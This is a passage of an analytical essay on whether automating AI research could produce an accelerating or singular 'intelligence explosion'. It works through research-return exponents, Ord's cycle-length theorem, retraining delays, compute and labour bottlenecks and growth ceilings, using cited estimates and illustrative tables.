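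Davidson and Thomas Houlden then asked how far such a loop could go, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. That estimate implies acceleration, but if r is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it is above 1 is only about 58 per cent.

Doing the division with published figures shows why the range is so wide. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown. Some cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while others cover the whole process of building a model. They also report that the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold each year. The table shows what r would be for each combination.

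| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues choose a threefold gain in efficiency and a threefold rise in effort, so their r is exactly 1. They know this is rough. They count compute for experiments, which has also grown about threefold a year, as part of research effort, but they do not know how companies divide their research budgets between people and chips.

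The first two rows come from the same research, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones. Researchers usually measure software progress as the gain in ability that extra training compute does not explain. If new algorithms mainly help ever larger models, some of that gain depends on compute continuing to grow. In that case, the r in the equation for p, which holds compute fixed, could be lower than the r we calculate from years when compute was growing rapidly.

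### The strength of a partly closed loop

All these estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. People still do much of it, so a gain in software efficiency increases the research effort by less than L = CA implies.

We can add this to the model with one more number. Let q be the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The feedback exponent becomes

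p = 1 + λq − β

and growth accelerates when r times q exceeds 1. If AI does all the research and L = CA, q is 1 and the old condition returns. If AI contributes nothing, q is zero and only the drag from harder ideas remains. Two people could therefore agree that r is 1.2 and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating on its own today, because they disagree about q.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate q using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI gives each model by combining many benchmarks. They first compare past models' scores with the compute used to train them, and infer that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They then ask how much each extra point adds to research effort. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores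 one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. On these figures r times q is about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

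The estimate is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. The survey also measured help with human work, which is only one part of research, since companies spend heavily on compute for experiments too. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research matches that share, making labour four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only the cube root of four, an increase of about 59 per cent.

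The next table shows the effect of these corrections. Its lower figure, twofold, is the top of the range found in a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The workers estimated their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to argue that the gain there is plausibly more than twofold.

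| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Labour's weight in research | Gain in research effort per point (per cent) | r times q, with r = 1 | Times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | All | 9 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Fourfold | One third | 2.9 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Twofold | All | 4.4 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Twofold | One third | 1.5 | 0.09 | 11 |

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam was more pessimistic in a September 2026 guest essay for the economics blog Noahpinion. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". The two rows that give labour a weight of one third produce figures close to his range, though he may have used different inputs. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making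 the same mistake.

So Naam disagrees with Eth and Davidson less than their headlines suggest. Naam's figure is for the loop seen in today's data, while theirs is for a loop in which AI has entirely replaced human researchers. If q rose from 0.2 to above 1, a loop that is now five times too weak could cross the threshold with no change in r. They do disagree about full autonomy, which Naam thinks would probably not be enough without a conceptual breakthrough.

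### How far automation could raise the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate q, which shows what might raise it. Companies can get more AI research done by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. They infer from older data on the trade-off between longer training and longer thinking that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the copies' importance should match their share of the budget.

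Multiplying these figures shows that, when r is 1, the strength of the loop is one to two times the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. If that share is a tenth, the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength needed for growth to accelerate. If it is half, the loop has between half and about all of the necessary strength. If AI researchers take up the whole budget, the loop has one to two times the necessary strength.

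No company has published that share, so nobody can say where on this scale the industry is, but the share has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9 per cent figure is an average over a period when AI went from giving little help to giving a lot, and the latest point on the index may well have added more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the data do not show a self-sustaining acceleration today but cannot rule one out in the near future.

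The rule's last step is also a weak point. A company would never spend its whole research budget on AI researchers if they needed compute to test their ideas. How close the share can get to one depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments, the main dispute about computing bottlenecks.

### Several weak loops together

Growth could still accelerate if r for software were below 1, because software is not the only technology that goes into AI. Better AI can also design better chips and earn money that pays for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in each sector raises the productivity of research in the others. In their model, growth accelerates if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

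A small example shows how loops can succeed together when each would fail alone. Let S be software efficiency and H be the quality of chips, and suppose that

dS/dt = S^0.8 H^0.3

dH/dt = H^0.8 S^0.3

If chips never improve, software has a feedback exponent of 0.8 and its growth slows down. The same is true of chips if software never improves. But if both start at the same level they stay equal, and each then grows as its own level to the power 0.8 + 0.3. That exponent is 1.1, so both reach a singularity. For larger networks, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of exponents exceeds 1. (The eigenvalue is a single number that measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself.)

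In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. The result shows that a modest amount of automation elsewhere can make up for software returns that fall somewhat short. This mechanism deserves more weight than the date, because any power law with an exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, and the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which sceptics doubt.

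Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of being enough to sustain acceleration by itself. It gives the chip technology loop about 65 per cent and the chip production loop about 80. These are judgements explained in words, not calculated from data. The loops with longer delays get higher odds, so the software loop, which has the shortest delays, is considered the least likely to work.

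The economic loop is slower still across a whole country, but a single company can already use it. When a better model brings in more revenue or investment, the company can buy chips and hire researchers long before AI visibly changes national output. Researchers who omit this loop will underestimate the total feedback, but to include it they have to estimate several more exponents, such as how much national output or company revenue rises with AI ability.

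### Why the data cannot yet decide

If research effort triples every year, software efficiency should improve 3.7-fold a year when r is 1.2 and 2.4-fold when r is 0.8. Telling the two apart would require measuring yearly software progress to within about 20 per cent, but published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Changing which estimate is used can reverse a conclusion. If Cunningham and colleagues had used the tenfold estimate, their r would have been 2.1, and even today's partly closed loop would have come out at about 1.2 and already be accelerating.

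Even with precise growth rates, dividing one by the other gives r only if both have been steady. Suppose that r is really 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) and that research effort has doubled every year for a long time. Then companies start tripling it every year. Software progress takes time to respond, so an economist who divides the two growth rates at that moment gets 0.76 and wrongly concludes that the loop must fizzle out. The ratio stays below 1 for about 20 months. A sudden slowdown in hiring would instead make the estimate too high. Steady growth is an especially poor assumption now, because OpenAI's use of AI in research has grown a hundredfold in half a year.

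We can also estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. Any pair with the same ratio fits the history equally well, but different pairs imply different speeds once AI takes over. History is a poor guide to λ too, because research teams have grown two- or threefold a year, and nobody has seen what happens when a company adds a hundred times as many researchers at once. If extra researchers get in one another's way much more at that scale, λ would fall just when acceleration depends on it. Epoch AI argues that such limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity.

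Finally, the past data come from human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that research gets harder at the same rate for AI as for humans as technology advances. AI systems might run out of the problems that suit them, such as speeding up existing code, and leave the rest about as hard as before. They might also find ideas that people would have missed. In either case, r would change when AI took over the research, and no measurement made beforehand could detect the change.

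Ho and Whitfill call for experiments in their title, and Cunningham and colleagues describe some. An AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, but using AI labour instead of human labour could make it cheaper. The company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but they would at least estimate the right quantity, which is how much progress extra researchers bring when nothing else changes.

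## How the length of each improvement cycle decides the shape

The returns to research determine how much each round improves AI, but not how long the round takes. The equation dA/dt = kA^p assumes that every gain in capability feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to find a better algorithm, train a new model with it and deploy that model before it can help find the next algorithm.

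*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the delay to the one between a loudspeaker and a microphone. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel 30 metres between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve approximates such short steps well enough. But a step in AI development can last months or years, and Ord argues that this changes which growth laws are possible.

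### Why cycles of fixed length rule out a singularity

Suppose that every cycle takes the same time. The equation for the slope then becomes a rule for the next level:

next A = A + f(A)

Only finitely many cycles fit between any two dates, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, no matter how fast f grows.

If f(A) = A^2, the hyperbola's rule, and capability starts at 1, the smooth equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. With yearly cycles, capability is only 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Each value is slightly more than the square of the one before, so the growth is double exponential. Even f(A) = e^A has no singularity with yearly cycles. Its values are 1, 3.7, 45 and about 3 × 10^19, and each further cycle adds another level of exponentiation.

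For smooth equations, Ord found only a narrow range of growth laws between exponential growth and singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time. When improvement cycles have a fixed length, every super-exponential curve falls within that range.

The smooth equation can still be useful as a warning. The next table divides the same year into more cycles and shrinks the gain per cycle in proportion. With ten cycles a year, for example, each cycle adds a tenth of A^2.

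| Cycles per year | Capability after one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.1 |
| 100 | About 30 |
| Smooth equation | Infinite |

With ten cycles a year, capability is only 6.1 at the date of the predicted singularity, but it passes 26 million about seven months later. The smooth equation wrongly predicts infinite capability, but its date for the explosive growth is only modestly too early.

An economist could object that research has no steps, because many teams work at once and their improvements arrive in a steady stream. Ord covers this case with a delayed equation, in which the slope today depends on capability at an earlier time:

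dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Overlapping projects make the curve smooth rather than stepped, but a fixed delay T still rules out a singularity. Over any period of length T, the slope depends only on capability levels reached before the period began. Those levels are finite, so the gain over the period is finite too.

### Ord's theorem

Cycles could also get shorter as AI improves. Ord calls the length of the nth cycle its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and proves a theorem about it. Capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

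- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- capability grows without bound as the number of cycles increases.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many cycles end before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, it stays finite however many cycles take place. But if the generation times have a finite total and capability grows without bound, infinitely many cycles end before that total time has elapsed, and capability passes every finite level by then.

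Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes break a journey into infinitely many steps. The table shows three ways cycles could shorten, with times in years.

| Length of the nth cycle | First 10 cycles | First 1,000 | First million | All cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | No limit |
| 1/n^1.01 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 100.6 |
| 1/2^n | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

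Cycles of length 1/n shrink towards zero too slowly to allow a singularity, but cycles of length 1/n^1.01 shrink just fast enough. Moravec found the same threshold for the speed of successive machines.

The first two rows are almost the same for the first million cycles, after which a cycle lasts about half a minute in both, so no measurement of real cycles could tell them apart. The singularity in the second row also requires impossibly short cycles. Halfway to it, each cycle would have to finish in less time than light takes to cross an atom.

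The two conditions are independent, so a huge gain in capability per cycle cannot make up for cycles that shorten too slowly. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second case has a singularity, despite its much smaller gains.

Ord concludes that singular growth depends almost entirely on shortening each step. The growth rate is the improvement per cycle divided by the cycle's length, so a finite improvement can give an infinite rate only if the length shrinks to zero. The improvement per cycle can even get smaller, as long as the total still grows without bound.

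As with the smooth equations, whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows. If capability starts at 1 and the first cycle takes a year, the case with enormous gains has no singularity, yet it reaches 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10^620 within 25 months. The case with tiny gains takes a century to reach its singularity, and one day beforehand it has added only about 1,050 to its starting level.

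### Doubling time and generation time

Forecasters usually track doubling time, which combines the length of a cycle with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / number of doublings per cycle

A cycle that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling time is convenient for comparing trends, but it hides the quantity the theorem depends on.

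Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model squares the capability of the last, from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. The first year brings one doubling, the second brings two and the third brings four, so the doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three. By the tenth year it is 17 hours. These are averages, because capability stays flat for a year and then jumps. Since the generation time stays at one year, there is no singularity.

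In Solomonoff's series, the doubling time halves after every doubling. Here it halves only once a year, so the number of doublings per year doubles. The first year has one doubling, the second has two of six months each, and the third has four of three months each. The doubling times don't sum to a finite limit, because each year's doublings add another year to the total.

As with the smooth double exponential, a shrinking doubling time does not show that a singularity lies ahead. To judge that, we would have to know whether the cycles are getting shorter, how quickly, and how short they could get.

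### How long the cycles take

Ord gives rough lengths for some of the loops through which AI could improve AI. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Designing better pretraining takes months. Designing a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can take seconds.

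Ord gives no figures for chip design or for post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. The generation time for chip design should fall between those for lithography and pretraining, because a new chip does not require a new kind of factory but still has to be manufactured. Outsiders have little information about the generation time for post-training. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

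Pretraining is better documented. Epoch AI lists training times for notable models up to July 2025, including these leading language models:

| Model | Published | Training time (days) | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
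| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

In a separate analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time at the frontier had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This part of the cycle was therefore getting longer, whereas a singularity requires cycles to get shorter. In the table, though, all the growth came before 2023, and the last four models took about three months each to train.

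Those three months were largely a choice. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so at that pace xAI could have matched GPT-4's compute in five or six days. Like its competitors, xAI used its extra computing power to train a bigger model instead of finishing sooner.

Epoch AI also estimated how long a training run can usefully be. A developer who wants the best model by a given date can start early and train for longer, or start late and use better chips and algorithms. The best compromise was estimated to be a run of 8.6 months, with a plausible range of 6 to 14.

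This figure depends on how fast algorithms and chips improve. Algorithms improve about 3-fold a year and chips about 1.35-fold for the same money, which together give a continuous growth rate of 1.4 per year. The best length for a training run is one divided by that rate, or 0.71 years. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, this formula suggests the best length would fall to about a month. Companies would then have a reason to shorten their training runs as progress accelerated, because a long run would be out of date before it finished.

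### Whether retraining blocks acceleration

Retraining seems to be a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a year-long cycle consists of 275 days of research and 90 days of training. If AI makes the research a hundred times faster but training takes as long as before, the cycle still lasts 93 days, which is only about four times as fast.

Tom Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He starts from his estimate that, once AI does all AI research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

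To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time. They can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration still happens but takes about 20 per cent longer.

If the pace doubles after N doublings of efficiency, the feedback exponent p is 1 + 1/N. Retraining changes N to N + 1, which lowers p from 1.2 to about 1.17 in Davidson's central case. In a very aggressive case where N is 1, p falls from 2 to 1.5. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most, but it never stops the acceleration because p always stays above 1.

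Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of what happens if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Its results are in months from full automation to the model's singularity:

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In Davidson's spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 per cent longer in his simpler analysis. He attributes the difference to when companies start shortening their training runs. The simpler analysis assumes they have been doing so all along, whereas the spreadsheet starts with runs of the old length. He concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if the first fully automated researcher takes three months to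 train. It becomes much more plausible if runs have already shortened to a month or less, or if companies can make large improvements to a finished model without retraining it.

Some of the delay in the spreadsheet comes from dividing the compute rather than from waiting for a run to finish. The version with retraining sets aside half of the compute for training, and the model assumes that halving the compute for research doubles the time needed for a given amount of it. With an initial run of 30 days, this could account for most of the slowdown.

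The spreadsheet also doesn't quite represent retraining from scratch. Each day's training adds to what the AI has already learned, and the improvement is available immediately, so capability rises smoothly with no cycle that has to finish first. This is why the spreadsheet can still produce a singularity, which Ord's theorem would rule out if each training run had a minimum length.

Davidson's main argument is compatible with the theorem because it allows training times to halve repeatedly. Progress can accelerate despite retraining for as long as the runs can keep getting shorter. He notes that repeated halving works only if developers can spread the training over enough chips working in parallel, and that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they cannot. His argument and the theorem therefore differ less on whether retraining matters than their conclusions suggest.

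### From one exponential to a faster one

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI may shorten each cycle by a large factor, but he expects every cycle to have some minimum length. Capability can then grow no faster than it would if every cycle had been that short from the start. Once cycles reach the minimum, growth becomes linear if each cycle adds a fixed amount, or exponential if each adds a fixed percentage.

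Very short loops do not get around this, because they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent could redesign its own scaffold every few seconds, but the model inside the scaffold would stay the same. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly.

He considers a fixed percentage gain per cycle quite plausible and describes the path that would follow. The table adds invented numbers, with a gain of 20 per cent per cycle and a minimum cycle of one week.

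| Phase | Cycle length | Growth | Line on a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed research | One year | 20 per cent a year | Straight |
| AI takes over the work | Falls from a year to a week | Speeds up | Bends upward |
| Fully automated research | One week | 20 per cent a week | Straight and much steeper |
| Saturation | One week | Falls towards zero | Flattens |

Suppose that each cycle in the second phase takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If this continued for ever, the cycles would take ten years in total and end in a singularity. If no cycle can be shorter than one week, the acceleration stops after 9.8 years, when capability has risen about a thousandfold. At the ten-year mark, capability is about 5,000 times its starting level and growing by 20 per cent a week.

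For those 9.8 years, the path is identical to one that leads to a singularity. A forecaster could fit a hyperbola to it very closely and roughly predict when a dramatic change would happen, but would be wrong about what the change would be. Ord expects a real transition to be less abrupt, with the rise in the growth rate tapering off towards the end of the second phase, so the hyperbola would stop fitting somewhat earlier.

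Growth in the third phase depends heavily on the minimum cycle length. With a minimum of one week, capability in that phase grows about 13,500-fold a year. With a minimum of three months, about the length of the training runs that Epoch AI recorded, the acceleration would stop after less than eight years, when capability had risen 13-fold. Capability would then roughly double every year. Both paths have the same gain per cycle and the same upward bend, and neither has a singularity.

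The final phase begins when capability approaches a ceiling, which might come from hardware, algorithms or training data. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, growth of 20 per cent a week would cover the remaining distance in about nine months. The period of very fast growth could therefore be much shorter than the build-up to it.

The theorem does not imply that the second phase will happen, since that depends on whether AI can take over the research and how hard the remaining problems are. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he thinks many of the same dangers would arise if AI only made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its old shape, because each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

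## Bottlenecks and ceilings that would flatten the curve

A minimum cycle length is one of several limits that could stop growth from accelerating. A bottleneck limits how fast capability can grow, and a ceiling limits how high it can get. On a logarithmic plot, a bottleneck stops the line from getting steeper, though the line can keep rising forever, while a ceiling eventually makes it flat.

### When more thinking stops helping

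AI research needs thinking, which produces ideas, and computing power, which tests them. Better software multiplies the AI researchers that a company can run, but it does not add any chips for their experiments. Economists often model such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the total research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight given to computing power. F is calculated by raising each input to a power, taking the weighted average and then undoing the power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case more of one adds little without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

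Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and only labour increases. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/K + 1/L). Ten units of labour then give a research effort of 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
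| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | No limit | No limit |

If the stock of chips is fixed, any elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) below 1 limits research effort, but the limit can be very high. With λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, at 0.6, unlimited labour would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast if σ is 0.5, and about 42 times as fast if σ is 0.9. Neither speed-up would last, because effort would stop rising while ideas kept getting harder to find. Software progress could therefore make a large temporary jump without more chips, but it could not keep accelerating.

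### Whether computing power and labour are substitutes

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for explosive growth when AI does the research and the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, as before. If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must be larger than β, which is a stricter condition. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

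They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that wants the most research for its money should respond by using more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per researcher by 2 per cent.

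Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. For the second, they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its leading models, and the estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

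The two specifications give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of compute and the second uses the price of an experiment at the largest scale. If wages stay the same, the price of compute halves and the largest training runs become ten times larger, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. During these years, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. In the first specification, the input had become cheaper, so the growing share suggests that it could replace labour. In the second, the input had become more expensive, so the growing share suggests that the companies couldn't do without it.

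The data are too weak to show which specification is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff numbers count people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information, a technology news site, had reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it keeps the number of large experiments constant. Any change in experiments per researcher therefore comes entirely from changes in staff numbers.

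The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, which is below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, although they call the results of their checks qualitatively similar. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.89 would still allow unlimited labour to multiply research effort about 300-fold. The formula also assumes that σ is the same at every ratio of labour to compute, and full automation would push that ratio far beyond anything in the data.

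### Cheaper experiments

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run them faster and faster. Extra labour can also go into choosing experiments more carefully, or into testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were a reliable guide, a company could run 1,000 of them with the compute for one full-scale experiment.

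Whitfill and Wu's second specification responds to the point about efficiency. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but they also let a company train a more capable model on the same chips. If experiments are useful only at the scale of the newest model, the company can run no more of them on those chips than before. The dispute depends on whether discoveries made on small or old models still hold for the newest ones. If they do, software progress eases its own compute bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, which seems fair.

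Cunningham and colleagues point out that, besides experiments, a company needs compute to run its AI researchers and to train the final model, so a shortage for either purpose could weaken the loop.

### Weak links in a partly automated economy

A similar problem arises when AI can do some tasks but not others. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving industries grow. Economic growth then depends on what is essential but hard to improve.

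Aghion and colleagues apply this to research, with tasks as complements. If ideas are getting harder to find, automating a fixed share of research tasks once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, human researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher constant rate. Automating every task leads to a singularity. When σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. In one example, AI does half the tasks in production and half in research, and a singularity follows if output rises faster than the square root of the stock of ideas.

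Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much an economy's output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Tasks done infinitely well | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
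|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 per cent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95 per cent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The middle row also roughly applies to AI research, since salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If thinking became free and unlimited while the supply of everything else stayed the same, research effort would be multiplied by between 1.2 and 3.4.

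Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth with σ set at 0.3. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American private business, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. In the slower simulation, permanently reserving 3 per cent of tasks for people makes no visible difference for 75 years, so early growth figures would not reveal the eventual bottleneck.

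These numbers come from a March 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti call preliminary. They identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they describe as "heroic". They also chose the rate at which people get better at their tasks, 0.5 per cent a year, partly by introspection.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same logic to argue that the last tasks AI takes over are also the last bottlenecks, so if full automation is possible, it is hard to see how growth could fail to explode once those tasks are automated. In a blog post replying to Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040,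 expecting automation to happen sooner than Jones assumes.

The shape of the curve depends on how the last tasks disappear. Suppose that σ is 0.5, every task initially costs the same, and AI does each task it takes over infinitely well. If AI takes over a tenth of the original tasks every year, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives an output of 10/(10 − t) after t years, a hyperbola that goes to infinity in year ten. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every year, output doubles every year and never becomes infinite. (Moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks would square the gains, but the first curve would still have a singularity and the second would still be exponential.)

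In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI helps improve technology, and better technology both makes AI research labour cheaper and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it addresses the human bottleneck but not the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

### Why a ceiling is invisible from below

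Growth that approaches a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve. The simplest equation for such a curve is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

M is the ceiling. While A is tiny compared with M, the bracket is almost 1, so growth is nearly exponential. The relative growth rate falls as A rises. Halfway to the ceiling, it is half its original value and the curve is steepest.

The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with a logistic curve that has the same k and a ceiling of 1 million.

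| Year | Exponential | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 512,000 |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 971,000 |

After ten years, the curves differ by 0.1 per cent, far less than the error in any measurement of technology. Raising the ceiling to a billion would delay the flattening by ten years but hardly change the first ten years. Early data therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

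In hyperbolic growth, the effect of a ceiling stays hidden for even longer. Suppose A follows the equation dA/dt = kA^2(1 − A/M), again with a ceiling of 1 million, and would rise from 1 to infinity in ten years without the ceiling. The curves with and without the ceiling differ by less than 1 per cent until four days before the end of the ten years. The curve with the ceiling reaches half the ceiling about an hour after the ten years end.

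An exponential with the same initial growth rate, 10 per cent a year, would take 138 years to reach 1 million times its starting level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a hyperbola can therefore fail much sooner than an exponential, even if both fail at the same level.

### How far away the ceilings are

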